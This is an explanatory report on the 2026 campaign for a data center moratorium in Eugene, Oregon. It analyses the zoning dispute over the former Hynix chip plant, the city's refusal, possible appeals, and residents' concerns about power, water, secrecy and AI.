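# The call for a data center moratorium in Eugene, Oregon

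## What is being argued about in Eugene, and who decides?

On September 14, 2026, dozens of residents packed City Hall in Eugene, Oregon, and called on the City Council to impose a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on data center development (Graham, 2026, *Eugene residents call for moratorium on data centers*, for the public radio station KLCC). In July, an unnamed buyer had asked the city whether a data center could go into Eugene's closed Hynix computer chip plant. Eugene had no moratorium as of late November. No outlet had reported a vote for one, and residents, including Pardee (2026, *Public comment*), were still speaking against data centers at the council's November 23 meeting.

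Six days before the September meeting, city planners told the buyer in a letter that the zoning at the plant does not allow a data center. The project had no building application, and residents wanted broader protection than the letter, which covers only one zone and which the buyer can appeal to a state board. The environmental group Beyond Toxics asked for a "permanent ban, or at the very least, a moratorium" in its *Eugene Anti-Data Center Campaign Testimony Guide* (2026), a set of talking points for people who planned to speak that night. The buyer's attorney, Bill Kloos, disagrees with the planners. He argued that a data center could count as an information technology business, which the code already permits there, according to KLCC's *Eugene says zoning doesn't allow data centers at former Hyundai/Hynix campus* (2026).

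### Data centers, ordinary and hyperscale

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. The City of Eugene, in its method for setting charges on new development, describes data centers as "free-standing, warehouse-type facilities" with few employees and visitors. That description omits the machinery that worries neighbors. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs fans, chillers or evaporating water to remove it, and operators commonly keep diesel generators on site for power failures.

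Kadoa's *Eugene, OR Data Centers*, a company's tracker based on building permits and public facility records, lists three data centers operating in Eugene: one at the University of Oregon, one at the Lane Council of Governments and one belonging to a firm named Data Center West. The dispute is mostly about much larger buildings, and none of these three set it off.

A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts, a rate of electricity use equal to 1,000 kilowatts each. In a guide citing the International Energy Agency, Beyond Toxics puts a conventional data center at about 25 megawatts and a very large, or "hyperscale," one at around 100. The group equates these with roughly 20,000 and 80,000 homes. Those home counts are loose estimates, because the guide's own figure of 1.5 kilowatts per house gives about 17,000 and 67,000, and a data center's capacity is the most it can draw rather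 than its average use. The fourfold difference between the two classes is more reliable than the home counts.

Demand for both kinds was rising before generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, and AI has sped it up. Developers train a large model on thousands of specialized chips running together, then need more chips to respond to users. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a federal lab, found that the power demand of US data centers has tripled over the past decade and that forecasters expect the growth to accelerate. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), however, quotes an assessment that data centers carry "perhaps the highest forecast uncertainty of any relevant large end use today."

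AI is also part of what people are angry about. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* describes opposition to the buildings as a proxy for wider unease about AI's economic, environmental and social effects, and the comments in Eugene fit that description. The presenter who introduced the broadcast of Pardee's remarks said the November 23 speakers' subjects ranged from surveillance and mass layoffs to billionaires and environmental justice. A land use code can regulate noise, generators and a building's location, but it can do very little about layoffs or billionaires, so even a complete victory for the campaign would leave many of those concerns unaddressed.

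Oregon has attracted data centers since well before the current boom. Amazon Web Services began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties, in the state's northeast, 15 years ago, according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Beyond Toxics' *Data Centers* attributes the state's appeal to water, cheaper electricity and a history of chip-making. Property tax breaks have also helped. In *Response to Questions on US DOE Collaborations Advancing Rapid Load Additions Funding*, Splitt (2026) told legislators on behalf of the Oregon Department of Energy that growth is now "some of the fastest in the country."

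### Moratorium, ban, zoning rule, refusal

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a type of development. Hillsboro, a Portland suburb with 21 data centers built or under construction, adopted Oregon's first data center moratorium in July 2026. For 120 days, the city would not accept land use applications for new or expanded data centers, or for large battery storage sites, according to City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026). Buildings already in use can keep operating. When Mattoon, Illinois, passed its own moratorium in September, City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) told residents that existing businesses could stay open.

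The pause is supposed to give a city time for other work. In Seattle, according to the City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, the city is to carry out a set of impact studies while the freeze on new sites lasts.

A moratorium also has to define which data centers it covers, and cities have set thresholds well below hyperscale. Mattoon's applies to anything larger than 21,780 square feet, about half an acre. The Hynix plant, at 1.2 million square feet, is about 55 times that size. Hillsboro's covers data centers that are a site's "primary use," which the city defines as taking up more than 20 percent of the floor area, more than 20 percent of the original construction value, or more than 20 percent or 20 megawatts of the electrical capacity, so it doesn't cover an office with a modest server room. Eugene would face the same drafting problem,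 since a moratorium on "data centers" with no threshold could apply to an expansion at the university as well as to another project like Hynix.

A permanent ban has no end date, which matters politically as well as legally. Axios reports a May 2026 poll of 6,872 registered voters nationwide in which nearly half supported a temporary pause on new construction, while less than a majority opposed data centers outright. The pollster, Milltown Partners, advises leading AI labs, and national results are weak evidence of opinion in a city like Eugene. Still, some people who would support a pause would presumably not support a ban, which may be one reason campaigners asked for both.

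Zoning restrictions are lasting rules on where a use may go and how much of it is allowed, and they can still permit some. The City of Hillsboro has proposed to prohibit stand-alone data centers in all its commercial and urban center zones and in all but two of its industrial zones. In those two, it would cap them at 215 and 310 acres. Data centers the city has already approved take up about 203 and 293 of those acres, so the proposal would come close to banning new ones, leaving room for roughly 12 more acres in one zone and 17 in the other.

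A city can also refuse a single project. In May 2026, the city council of La Pine, a small town in central Oregon, rejected a data center proposed for its industrial park after many residents made clear they did not want it (OPB, 2026). Such a vote decides only one proposal, and another developer can still apply. The Eugene planners' letter of September 8 did even less, because nobody had proposed a specific project. It answered a zone verification request, which is a written question about whether the code allows a given use on a given property.

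*New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, uses "moratorium" in a different sense, for a state law called House Bill 4084. The law has kept new data centers out of the enterprise zone program, which exempts qualifying new investment from property tax for some years, since June 5. The exclusion lasts until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends. It makes a new data center more expensive to own, but it does not stop anyone from building one in Eugene.

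### Who holds which power

A data center needs a site where the land use code allows it and a utility that can serve it. In Eugene, different elected bodies control the code and the utility.

Eugene's mayor and eight councilors make the city's ordinances, including its zoning rules. For example, the council adopted the City of Eugene's *Ordinance Concerning Employment and Industrial Zones* (2014) on May 14, 2014, and Mayor Piercy signed it the next day. The ordinance created the Campus Employment zone, or E-1, which now covers the Hynix site and is meant for firms with many workers per acre and few effects on their neighbors. The council could also adopt a moratorium, within limits set by Oregon law. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Data center not permitted under zoning of former Hynix factory, city says* (2026), the council has tentatively scheduled a discussion of data centers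 in the land use code for December 14. Councilors control when the subject comes up because they vote on their own tentative agenda, as the Eugene City Council's *Minutes* (2025) show they did in November 2025.

Speaking at a council meeting is different from testifying on an ordinance. The September 14 comments came during the public forum, the part of a regular meeting open to any speaker. When the council changes the land use code, it holds a hearing on a particular draft. People who may later want to challenge the result before the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA), the state body that reviews local land use decisions, have to prepare early. City of Eugene's *Public Health Standards*, the page for another code project, tells them to raise each issue in writing before the comment period closes, in enough detail for the city to respond. The rule applies to developers and neighbors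 alike. If Eugene drafts data center rules, detailed written testimony will matter more on appeal than the number of people who attend.

The council appoints the city manager, who runs the city's staff and can issue administrative orders. Two days after the meeting, the manager, Jenny Haruyama, used that power to ban city employees from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). In these contracts, officials promise a developer to keep a project's details secret. The manager's orders bind city employees but do not change what an owner may build.

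Planning staff interpret the code that the council has written. The September 8 letter came from the planning and development director, Alissa Hunter, and a city spokesperson told KLCC that the decision applies only to whether E-1 allows a data center. Hunter noted that the council added data centers to no zone's list of allowed uses in 2014. That may indicate how planners would treat land elsewhere in the city, but it is not a ruling, and LUBA could read the code differently on appeal.

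The Eugene Water & Electric Board (EWEB), the city's publicly owned utility, is responsible for power and water. According to Wikiwand's *Eugene Water & Electric Board*, it dates from 1911, serves more than 86,000 customers, and operates under a city charter, but its five commissioners have full control over electric and water policy. Eugene's voters elect four of them by ward and one at large. A council moratorium would stop planners from accepting data center applications, but it would not set electricity prices or determine how much electricity EWEB has available to sell.

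Some residents have taken their case to the utility. On October 6, the vice chair of Churchill Area Neighbors, the association whose boundaries include the Hynix site, told the commissioners that her members expected "complete transparency" about EWEB's dealings with any data center applicant. Commissioner John Brown replied that the board had no hidden agendas and already had policies on "big, big loads" and on water (Whole Community News, *EWEB hears public comment on data centers, fish passage*, 2026). Brown did not say what those policies require, and his answer is of little use to the neighbors until someone explains them.

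Oregon's POWER Act of 2025, meant to keep other customers from paying data centers' power costs, covers investor-owned utilities such as Portland General Electric and Pacific Power, but not the publicly owned EWEB. EWEB says its customers already have similar protections because the community owns the utility. But Beyond Toxics expects data center companies to seek out cities with public utilities in the hope of cheaper power and lighter regulation.

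Lane County's elected commissioners control land use outside the cities, so under a Eugene moratorium a developer could still look at county land a few miles away. Campaigners have noticed this, and on Election Day, November 3, residents asked the county to ban data centers. One of them, Robert Brock, complained that developers want their projects "kept under wraps until it's too late to stop construction," according to Whole Community News' *Public comments ask Lane County to ban data centers* (2026).

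The state sets the framework for these decisions. The City of Eugene's *Eugene City Zoning Code* includes carrying out state and federal law among its purposes, and the Legislature can change what cities must allow or may forbid. Governor Tina Kotek can do less on her own. She supports local moratoriums, and on September 8 she ordered state agencies to stop acting on requests to use state-owned land for data centers, whether by sale, lease, easement or permit. The order does not cover a privately owned factory in west Eugene. Kotek needs legislators to approve a statewide halt on construction, and Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) reports that she wants them to pass one in the 2027 session.

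A statewide moratorium would presumably bind Eugene whatever its council decided. It would also bind places that want data centers, and their leaders have objected. OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) reports complaints from rural officials that Kotek's plan had blindsided them.

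## Why did a closed chip plant start the dispute?

The chip plant at 1830 Willow Creek Circle in west Eugene has been closed since 2008. The South Korean company Hynix invested $1.5 billion in it and began making memory chips there around 1998, but shut it after the market for them declined. It had been the region's biggest factory, and 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. That total seems to include contractors, because Kaiser, in *JLL Brings 1.2M-SF Former Eugene Hynix Factory Back to Market*, put the workforce at 1,100 employees and 300 contractors.

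No later owner restored production on that scale. The chipmaker Avago, which became Broadcom, bought the plant for $21 million in 2015 and planned a $400 million refit, but dropped the plan. Corning bought it for $13.4 million in 2017. By March 2020 the plant was up for auction, with bids starting at $1.5 million, a thousandth of what Hynix had invested.

Stratacache, an Ohio company that makes digital displays, bought the plant that spring. In October 2025, its chief executive, Chris Riegel, was still telling KLCC about plans to make LEDs narrower than a human hair there, and about the first equipment for a pilot line, according to OPB's *Eugene building that sparked data center concerns now for sale* (2026). By the following September, Lookout Eugene-Springfield described Stratacache's operations at the site as dormant.

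An empty chip factory has a large electrical connection, which data center developers badly want. In 2025 the real estate brokerage Colliers was advertising about 150 acres next to the plant to "mission-critical and power-intensive users." Its brochure, *Eugene Technology Center Land*, never mentions data centers by name, but "mission-critical" is a common trade term for them. The main selling point is an 84-megawatt substation already on the site, with room for two more transformers that would raise the total to 164 megawatts. The existing substation could in principle feed three conventional 25-megawatt data centers, and the enlarged one could feed a hyperscale building. But the brochure is sales material, and a substation's rating is not a promise from EWEB to supply that much electricity.

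### What the buyer's attorney asked for

Bill Kloos, a land use attorney who has represented many prominent businesses in Lane County, wrote to the city's planners on July 14, 2026. In *Request for Zone Verification Letter*, Kloos (2026) said his client had the campus "under contract" and meant to "redevelop, reuse, and market" it. "Market" may mean that the client planned to find a data center operator rather than be one, which would also explain why the request contained so little about any actual project.

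According to the letter, which the City of Eugene posted in its public files as ZVR 26-050, the campus covers about 200 acres, 120 of them vacant, serviced and ready to develop. The buildings total about 1.2 million square feet, of which the fabrication plant takes up 850,000. The rest is a clean room, a utility building and offices.

Kloos made the request under section 9.1080 of the Eugene Code. Under that section, the planning and development director decides whether a use missing from a zone's list is permitted, needs further approval, or is prohibited. The director must apply the zone's requirements and consider how the use operates, the bulk and size of its buildings, and the parking and traffic it creates.

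The definition on file with the City of Eugene describes a data center as a facility used mainly to operate servers and related network, storage, cloud and AI equipment. It sets no limit on floor area, power, cooling water or generators. Both a web-hosting company with a few racks of servers and a 100-megawatt building full of AI chips would meet it. Kloos presumably wanted a favorable answer to cover as many future tenants as possible, but the broad definition also made his case harder because the city could answer with the largest possible facility in mind.

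Kloos conceded that the use table for E-1 does not name data centers, but he argued that this didn't matter because section 9.1080 exists to classify uses that the table leaves out. He said the defining feature of a data center is that it provides information technology services through computers and networks. His comparison, which is on file with the City of Eugene, was that data centers have more in common with cloud computing and business-to-business technology services than with shops, heavy industry or utilities. He therefore classified them as Information Technology Services, which E-1 permits outright.

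Kloos also asked about a future occupant that might combine servers with research, manufacturing, offices and warehousing on one campus. He wanted the city to treat the whole campus as permitted as long as each part was either permitted or supported a part that was. E-1 does allow accessory uses, meaning those incidental to a site's main use, so a chip designer could have a server room. The argument is much weaker for a campus with one small laboratory and a million square feet of servers, because the servers would be the main use and would have to qualify on their own.

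Kloos asked the City of Eugene to confirm that the property was in E-1 and that E-1 permits data centers as well as the manufacturing, research, warehousing and office uses he had described. He also asked it to confirm that an owner could combine all of these, along with support equipment such as cooling systems and backup power, and that none of them needed a conditional use permit or any other discretionary approval.

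The request about discretionary approval would have mattered most to neighbors. In Oregon, a discretionary permit generally comes with a public hearing or the chance to ask for one. Kloos acknowledged that a project would still need building, fire, utility and environmental permits, but those would not reopen the question of whether a data center belonged on the site. A yes from the planners in the summer of 2026 could have settled that question before the public knew who the buyer was or how large a data center the buyer wanted.

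### The city's reasons for refusing

Hunter, the planning director, answered on September 8. She treated the request as only about data centers, though Kloos had also asked about other uses. Manufacturing, research and offices are on the E-1 list, so her refusal does not prevent a new owner from using the plant for them.

Hunter argued mainly from the code's history. The council added the Information Technology Services category in 2001, before modern cloud computing and AI, and she wrote that councilors then "could not have intended" it to cover large modern data centers. By 2014, when the council left data centers off every zone's list, cloud computing was widely available and companies were building data centers elsewhere in Oregon.

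This is the right kind of argument, because Oregon tribunals interpret an ordinance by asking what the people who enacted it intended. But it isn't conclusive, because a general term can cover things that nobody had seen when a council adopted it. "Software development", for example, surely includes phone apps, which hardly existed in 2001. The council's silence in 2014 is also ambiguous. Councilors may have wanted to keep data centers out, they may have assumed that the existing category covered them, or the subject may never have come up.

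Some of the category's wording was added after 2001. A draft of the 2014 ordinance, City of Eugene's *Employment and Industrial Zones*, marks "business-to-business services" as a staff addition. Kloos relied on that phrase, which is now in the code, and by Hunter's own account cloud computing was well known by the time it was added. This helps Kloos's case, but only a little, because staff added the phrase to the entry for e-commerce, next to call centers and online sales.

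Hunter also relied on the zone's purpose statement, under which E-1 is for firms that help diversify the economy, "typically have a large number of employees per acre," operate in a campus-like setting, and "do not generate offensive external impacts." She described the proposed use as "almost self-operating" and said data centers "notoriously" affect their neighbors with noise and exhaust from diesel generators and with warmer or more polluted water.

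The point about neighbors is harder to assess because Kloos had not described a cooling system or said how many generators there would be, so Hunter was judging data centers in general. E-1 expressly permits some uses that can also cause problems for neighbors, such as making chemicals and semiconductors, so the zone cannot be reserved for quiet offices. But data centers are not on the list of permitted uses, and the director has to look at how an unlisted use operates. It was fair to consider the generators and cooling equipment, since Kloos himself had included them as support functions.

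On building size, Hunter wrote that she could not tell whether a data center would meet the zone's criteria, since Kloos had not specified whether the client would use the whole plant, part of it or new buildings. This is the weakest of her grounds, because missing information is a reason to ask for more and doesn't by itself show that the code prohibits the use. The City of Eugene's *Employment and Industrial Zone Development Standards* includes a set of rules on appearance, streets and pedestrian access for new E-1 buildings of 25,000 square feet or more. A data center could presumably satisfy such rules with a better facade.

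Kloos had also offered the lack of traffic from visitors as a point in the client's favor, and planners do normally worry about too many cars. Hunter considered it "equally as relevant" that a data center would occupy an "immense amount" of employment land while attracting hardly any commuters. Section 9.1080 makes traffic a factor but doesn't specify whether more of it counts for or against a use, so her reading is possible. But it repeats the argument about jobs, since a site has few commuters when it has few workers.

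### Do the listed uses cover a data center?

The City of Eugene permits four uses in E-1 under Information Technology Services: computer networking, e-commerce, "Internet and Web Site," and software development. The entries for networking, websites and software each include "services and technical support center," which suggests the council was thinking of staffed offices.

Kloos's best case is the entry for internet and websites. Website hosting is an internet service that companies already offered in 2001, and it has always required a room full of servers, so a hosting business of modest size fits the entry reasonably well. Networking is a weaker match because few data centers exist mainly to provide it, though all of them contain network equipment. Software development is weaker still, because data centers only run software that people write elsewhere. A company that rents out server space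 sells to other businesses, but so do accountants and steel mills, so the word "e-commerce" before "business-to-business services" must limit what that phrase covers.

The argument is weakest for AI, because a building used for months to train a model may host no website and sell nothing online. Beyond Toxics told its supporters that data centers fit none of the four uses. That is about right for an AI training building but goes too far for a small hosting company, and Kloos's definition covers both types of data center.

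He can find limited support in the sentence at the top of the use table in the City of Eugene's *Employment and Industrial Zone Land Use and Permit Requirements*, under which the table's examples "are not exclusive." Some entries in the table include examples, such as bagel and donut shops under specialty food. But the four technology uses are separate entries, so the sentence does not clearly make them examples of a broader category.

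The rest of the zoning code is more of a problem for Kloos. The 2014 draft also permits the same computer networking and website uses in the general office zone and the main commercial zones. It permits them with limits in neighborhood commercial zones, where people are supposed to live within walking or cycling distance of new shops. It does not permit them in the heavy industrial zone, which lies along highways and railroads and next to the airport. If those terms cover data centers of any size, Eugene allows data centers among offices and stores but not in its heavy industrial zone. Height limits and other building standards would keep the biggest ones out of some of the permitted areas, but it is still hard to believe that a council intended this arrangement.

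However, until 2014 the code limited office space in this zone's business parks, and it counted Information Technology Services as an "industrial use," along with manufacturing, for that limit. So the council did not regard the category as ordinary office work. But the definition served a narrow purpose, and staff proposed deleting it in 2014 because the floor-space accounting had proved too complicated.

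On the text alone, Hunter has the stronger argument about a large data center, mostly because Kloos's reading leads to odd results in other zones. Her argument would be weaker if the case involved a small hosting company.

### How many jobs per acre?

Beyond Toxics estimated in its guide for speakers at the September meeting that a data center provides 20 to 50 long-term jobs. Even 50 jobs on the 120 developable acres would be only about 0.4 per acre.

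Wyn Manselle, a Eugene resident who also thought the zone ruled out a hyperscale data center, arrived at a much higher number in a letter to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. Manselle cited a 2024 study by the state of Virginia that put long-term employment at 50 people for every 250,000 square feet. At that rate, the plant's 1.2 million square feet would employ 240 people. Manselle's figure of about nine employees per acre is right only if the acres are acres of floor space. The plant has about 27.5 acres of floor space, and 240 divided by 27.5 is 8.7.

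So two opponents of the same project reached figures more than twenty times apart. The number of workers (240 against 50) and the acreage (27.5 against 120) contribute about equally, each differing more than fourfold. The table applies each acreage to both worker estimates and to the 1,400 people who worked at the plant under Hynix.

| Acres counted | Hynix, 1,400 workers | Data center, 240 workers | Data center, 50 workers |
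|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space of the plant (27.5) | 51 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Campus minus vacant developable land (80) | 17.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Vacant developable land (120) | 11.7 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Whole campus (200) | 7 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

The 120-acre figure is a poor choice for calculating workers per acre at a data center inside the existing plant, because Kloos gave it as the vacant part of the campus. Floor space is not much better, because the purpose statement is about firms using land, which includes parking, setbacks and lawns. At the Virginia ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, a one-story data center would have to cover its whole site to employ nearly nine people per acre, and the 2014 draft requires landscaping on at least 20 percent of an E-1 site. The most defensible figures use the whole campus or the 80 acres that include the plant. They give between one and three workers per acre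 on the higher estimate of 240 workers, which may itself be too high because it assumes that servers would fill the office building too.

The choice of acreage doesn't affect a comparison between the data center and another use of the same site. In every row, 240 workers are about a sixth of the Hynix workforce and 50 are less than a twenty-fifth. Semiconductor manufacturing is on the E-1 list, so the Hynix workforce is a fair guide to the employment the council had in mind.

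Still, the code sets no minimum number of workers. The statement applies "in general" to firms that "typically" have many workers, which is loose wording for a pass-or-fail test. E-1 also permits warehousing, which can likewise fill a very large building with few people, so the council accepted some uses with few jobs. The city has called data centers "warehouse-type facilities," but that doesn't make them warehouses, because the 2014 draft defines wholesale trade in terms of goods that arrive and leave by truck, rail or air. Hunter was right to use low employment as good evidence of what the zone is not for, but it probably could not support the refusal alone.

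The number of jobs the project would bring has little bearing on what the zone's present wording means, though it may be a reason for the council to change the zone. A supporter might point out that 240 jobs would be far more than the plant has offered for most of the past 18 years.

### What an appeal would involve

Neighbors as well as applicants can appeal a zone verification directly to LUBA, and Beyond Toxics has done so. State law does not treat a zone verification as a permit, so the city doesn't have to hold a hearing first.

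That appeal was part of a dispute over another Eugene zone verification. Eugene Clean Fuels wanted to transfer renewable diesel, aviation fuel and alcohol from rail cars to about 40 trucks a day in the Union Pacific yard. In May 2024 the city decided that the project was permitted because, it said, the land had no zoning. Beyond Toxics appealed, and the city withdrew the decision and accepted more than 200 written comments. It then found that the land was in the heavy industrial zone and that the project was a "Regional Distribution Center," which the zone prohibits. The company appealed, and the dispute ended in July 2025 when LUBA sent the verification back to the city.

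The city had classified the project as a regional distribution center because it matched the dictionary definitions of "regional," "distribution" and "center." Wilson (2025), in *Eugene Clean Fuels LLC vs. City of Eugene*, wrote for the board that the whole phrase might well mean something narrower. The heavy industrial zone also allows wholesale trade, which almost always involves distributing goods, and the city had not explained how that category differs from regional distribution centers. Wilson told the city to decide again using the factors for operations, size, parking and traffic. The project was outside the city limits, under a separate code for the urban fringe, but the wording on zone verification that Wilson quoted from that code matches what Kloos quoted from the city's own.

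Under Oregon law, LUBA generally defers to a city council's plausible reading of its own code, but it does not owe a planning director the same deference. Wilson did not discuss deference to staff. He treated the meaning of the code as a question of law, to be answered from its text, context and legislative history, and he found the city's approach wrong with no apparent deference to the director. He did not decide which of two standards of review applies to zone verifications, because the result would have been the same under either.

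Hunter's refusal looks stronger than the one LUBA sent back. She considered a data center's operations, size and traffic, as well as the history of the code, whereas the city had relied mainly on a dictionary in the fuel case. The most likely weakness is a failure to explain where a category stops, which Wilson also found in the fuel case. If Information Technology Services excludes "large modern data centers," the city should be able to explain what the category includes and whether it permits a small web host. The reasons that Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported do not include that explanation. Each side would also want the council's records from 2001 and 2014 in the city's file on the request, because LUBA has only limited power to consider local legislative history from outside that file.

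The buyer could win an appeal and still not be allowed to build a data center. In the fuel case, the company asked LUBA to classify the project, but the board declined and returned the question to the city. If the same happened to Kloos's client, the city could refuse again and give better reasons.

No outlet had reported an appeal by late November, and none had named the buyer. Appeals to LUBA are usually due 21 days after a land use decision becomes final, which would have been the end of September. It's also unclear whether the buyer still has a deal. Kloos had described the campus as "under contract" in July, but Hunter wrote in September only that the client "wishes to purchase the property." OPB reported on September 25, about two weeks after her letter, that the plant was on the open market with four lots totaling 197 acres. The sale may have collapsed, or Stratacache may have been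 looking for other offers in case it did. The listing had no price and included a warning to buyers that the city "will resist data center uses."

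## What did residents ask for, and what have officials done since?

The campaign against a data center at the Hynix plant began well before the city answered Kloos's request. He filed it on July 14, local news had reported it by July 20, and several organizations collected signatures against it over the summer. Their appeal, Beyond Toxics' *Sign Opposition to Data Center Development in Eugene*, asked residents to sign "their opposition to Zone Verification" for the campus. The organizers said data centers cause "offensive external impacts," a phrase from the E-1 purpose statement. Hunter relied on the same passage when she refused the request on September 8. She had to consider the zone's purpose with or without a petition, so the signatures probably didn't change the result. But planners could legally act on the organizers' argument, unlike some of what opponents have argued since.

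Campaigners then prepared for the council's September 14 meeting, its first after the summer break. *No Data Ctrs Eugene*, an event notice from the activist group Neighborhood Anarchists, invited people to City Hall that evening to demand a "complete ban." Unlike the notice, Beyond Toxics' testimony guide gave speakers a fallback, which was to ask for a moratorium if they could not get a permanent ban. The two texts' passages on electricity, diesel exhaust, noise and water are nearly identical, and both compare one conventional data center with 20,000 homes. Robert Brock, a member of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, repeated that comparison to the council in November. Speakers who give the same figure may all have taken it from one document.

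The argument most specific to Eugene in both texts concerned the city's climate recovery ordinance. Its goals include halving the community's fossil fuel use by 2030, and Beyond Toxics argued that a data center's electricity demand and diesel generators would undermine those goals. Planners had little room to consider this argument because section 9.1080 does not list climate as a factor. Councilors have more freedom when they write new rules, so the climate goals are more relevant to the requested ban than they were to the Hynix decision.

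Callee Ackland, a tenant rights advocate then running for city council in neighboring Springfield, called for a halt to new data centers in *communities need protections from data center boom*, an opinion piece published by Lookout Eugene-Springfield on August 24, 2026. Ackland wrote that more than 100 US communities had already enacted moratoriums. The piece also called for state rules on the power, water, pollution, heat and health effects of existing data centers. A moratorium like Hillsboro's would not provide those rules, because it does not apply to data centers already operating.

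Some residents asked for measures short of a moratorium. On September 8, the day of Hunter's refusal, Alejandro Garcia Iboa asked EWEB's commissioners to protect customers from "footing the bill for AI hyperscale data centers," according to Whole Community News' *Public comments on EWEB rates, data centers, safe water for food gardens* (2026). He also asked for more help for low-income customers and larger incentives for saving energy. EWEB could do all of this without the council changing the zoning code. Garcia Iboa said the state already had protections and that "we need to do better," which understated his case because the state's POWER Act does not cover EWEB.

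### The meeting on September 14

The guide told speakers to ask the city to decline the Hynix request, the first item on the campaigners' list, but the city had already done so six days before the council met. People still filled the council chambers and gathered outside the building, Graham reported, and public comment lasted 90 minutes.

Under the rules that Beyond Toxics passed on to its supporters, people who wanted to speak had to attend in person and sign up between 7:00 and 7:35 p.m., and the city put them in random order. Each speaker usually gets two and a half minutes, or less when many people sign up. Brock later told Lane County's commissioners that 72 people had signed up, almost all to talk about data centers. In 90 minutes, the council could have heard 36 of them at full length, or all 72 for 75 seconds each. Brock is an organizer with an interest in a high count, but his number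 is consistent with a full chamber and a crowd outside.

Speakers called for restrictions on data center development and for a moratorium. The campaign had already obtained the Hynix refusal, and these were the demands that still needed a council vote.

A packed public forum is good evidence that many people feel strongly, but it is a poor measure of what most residents think. Supporters were especially unlikely to show up because no company had applied to build anything in Eugene, so there was no employer, construction contract or promised tax payment to defend. The planners had received the buyer's case in writing two months earlier, and the buyer, who wished to stay anonymous, had an obvious reason not to speak in public.

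### Local costs, secrecy and AI itself

Residents made several different complaints to the council, EWEB and the county between September and November, and an official could resolve one without addressing the others.

Most speakers raised concerns about local effects. Laura Allen, the vice chair of Churchill Area Neighbors, told EWEB on October 6 that people near the Hynix site worried about energy and water use, their rates, and the health effects of living near a data center. Ackland, a renter, said higher electric bills could be "catastrophic" to working-class families' budgets. Kathy Ging told EWEB's commissioners about worries over data centers' water use but was not hostile to AI. Ging proposed town halls where customers could suggest uses for what Ging described as a $10 million line for AI in the utility's budget. One idea was to ask an AI how to irrigate garden beds most efficiently.

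Beyond Toxics says on its website that developers commonly require local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, and argues that this makes a project's effects "difficult if not impossible" for a community to evaluate. Someone who would welcome a data center on the right terms could still object to officials negotiating those terms in private. The complaint had a concrete basis in Eugene, where residents did not know the buyer's name and nobody had disclosed the building's size.

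Other speakers objected to what AI companies do with the buildings. Taryn Brevig told the council on November 23 that the industry had no safeguards for privacy, the environment or children. Jenn McEndree, speaking the same night as Pardee, said companies use AI to replace workers and armies use it in war, citing Israel's conduct and the American war in Iran. McEndree also connected data centers with the local campaign against Flock, a company that sells license plate cameras to police departments. Ackland complained about false information and the use of people's work without payment.

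Beyond Toxics shares some of these views. It grants that AI has promise in many fields, including environmental ones, but expects it to "decimate entry level jobs" and enrich shareholders. It left these points out of the guide for September 14, which covered zoning, energy, climate, air, noise and water. That was sensible, because a land use code can do little about layoffs. The speakers in November focused less on land use, either because they were less disciplined or perhaps because they were less interested in winning a land use case.

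Keeping data centers out of Eugene would do little about AI surveillance there. A camera on a city street can send its images to servers in another state, and the city controls its use mainly by deciding whether to buy it. A local employer can also replace staff with software that runs in Virginia. McEndree's argument makes more sense as a call to slow the industry everywhere. "Why should we allow this technology to grow," McEndree asked. Data centers are one part of the AI business that needs permission from local governments. If enough of those governments refuse, companies will have fewer sites to choose from and will pay more for them. Eugene's own contribution would be tiny, as any one participant's is in a boycott.

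The neighborhood association nearest the plant asked EWEB for openness but did not ask it to keep data centers out. Garcia Iboa wanted protection from costs. The groups with the broadest political programs, the anarchists and the socialists, asked for bans. Beyond Toxics is harder to fit into this rough pattern because it sought a permanent ban in Eugene but only a moratorium for Oregon as a whole, to last "until sustainability and equity are top priorities." A legislature would have to define that condition in measurable terms before anyone could tell when the moratorium should end.

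### The order on nondisclosure agreements

The city's first action after the meeting came on September 16, when City Manager Jenny Haruyama signed the order on nondisclosure agreements. *Eugene bans confidentiality agreements for data centers* (Chinowsky, 2026) described the order as following growing public scrutiny of such projects. The crowd at the meeting may well have hurried the order along, but because it came only two days later, staff may already have had a draft.

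The order has some practical value. An employee who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may have to refuse questions from a neighbor or a reporter, and possibly from a councilor. Without one, staff can't cite a contract with a developer as a reason not to answer. The order also took the city little effort, since it needed no hearing or council vote.

The order stops employees from promising silence, but it does not require applicants to disclose more. It would not have revealed the buyer of the Hynix plant, who stayed anonymous because Kloos left the name out of a public request. Oregon's public records law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets in some circumstances, whether or not anyone has signed an agreement. The city could require anyone asking about a data center to identify the owner and expected operator and to estimate the building's power and water use. That would probably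 help neighbors more than the order does.

Moore reported that the ban applies to city employees, which leaves out several people a developer might talk to. The council appoints the city manager, so Haruyama presumably cannot bind the mayor or councilors. EWEB's staff answer to a separate elected board. Leaving them out is probably the most important gap, because a developer needs to know early whether a site can get enough electricity and might approach the utility before talking to a planner.

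Three weeks after the order, Allen asked EWEB for openness. Commissioner Tim Morris, whose district includes the Churchill neighborhood, thanked her and said he appreciated that the neighbors had stayed engaged, according to Whole Community News. Commissioner John Brown told her the commissioners shared her concerns, but those who replied did not offer a rule like the city's.

An order limited to data centers may also be hard to apply when a buyer is vague about its plans. A company that wanted a confidentiality agreement could describe a mixed project like the one in Kloos's letter as a technology campus and mention the servers later.

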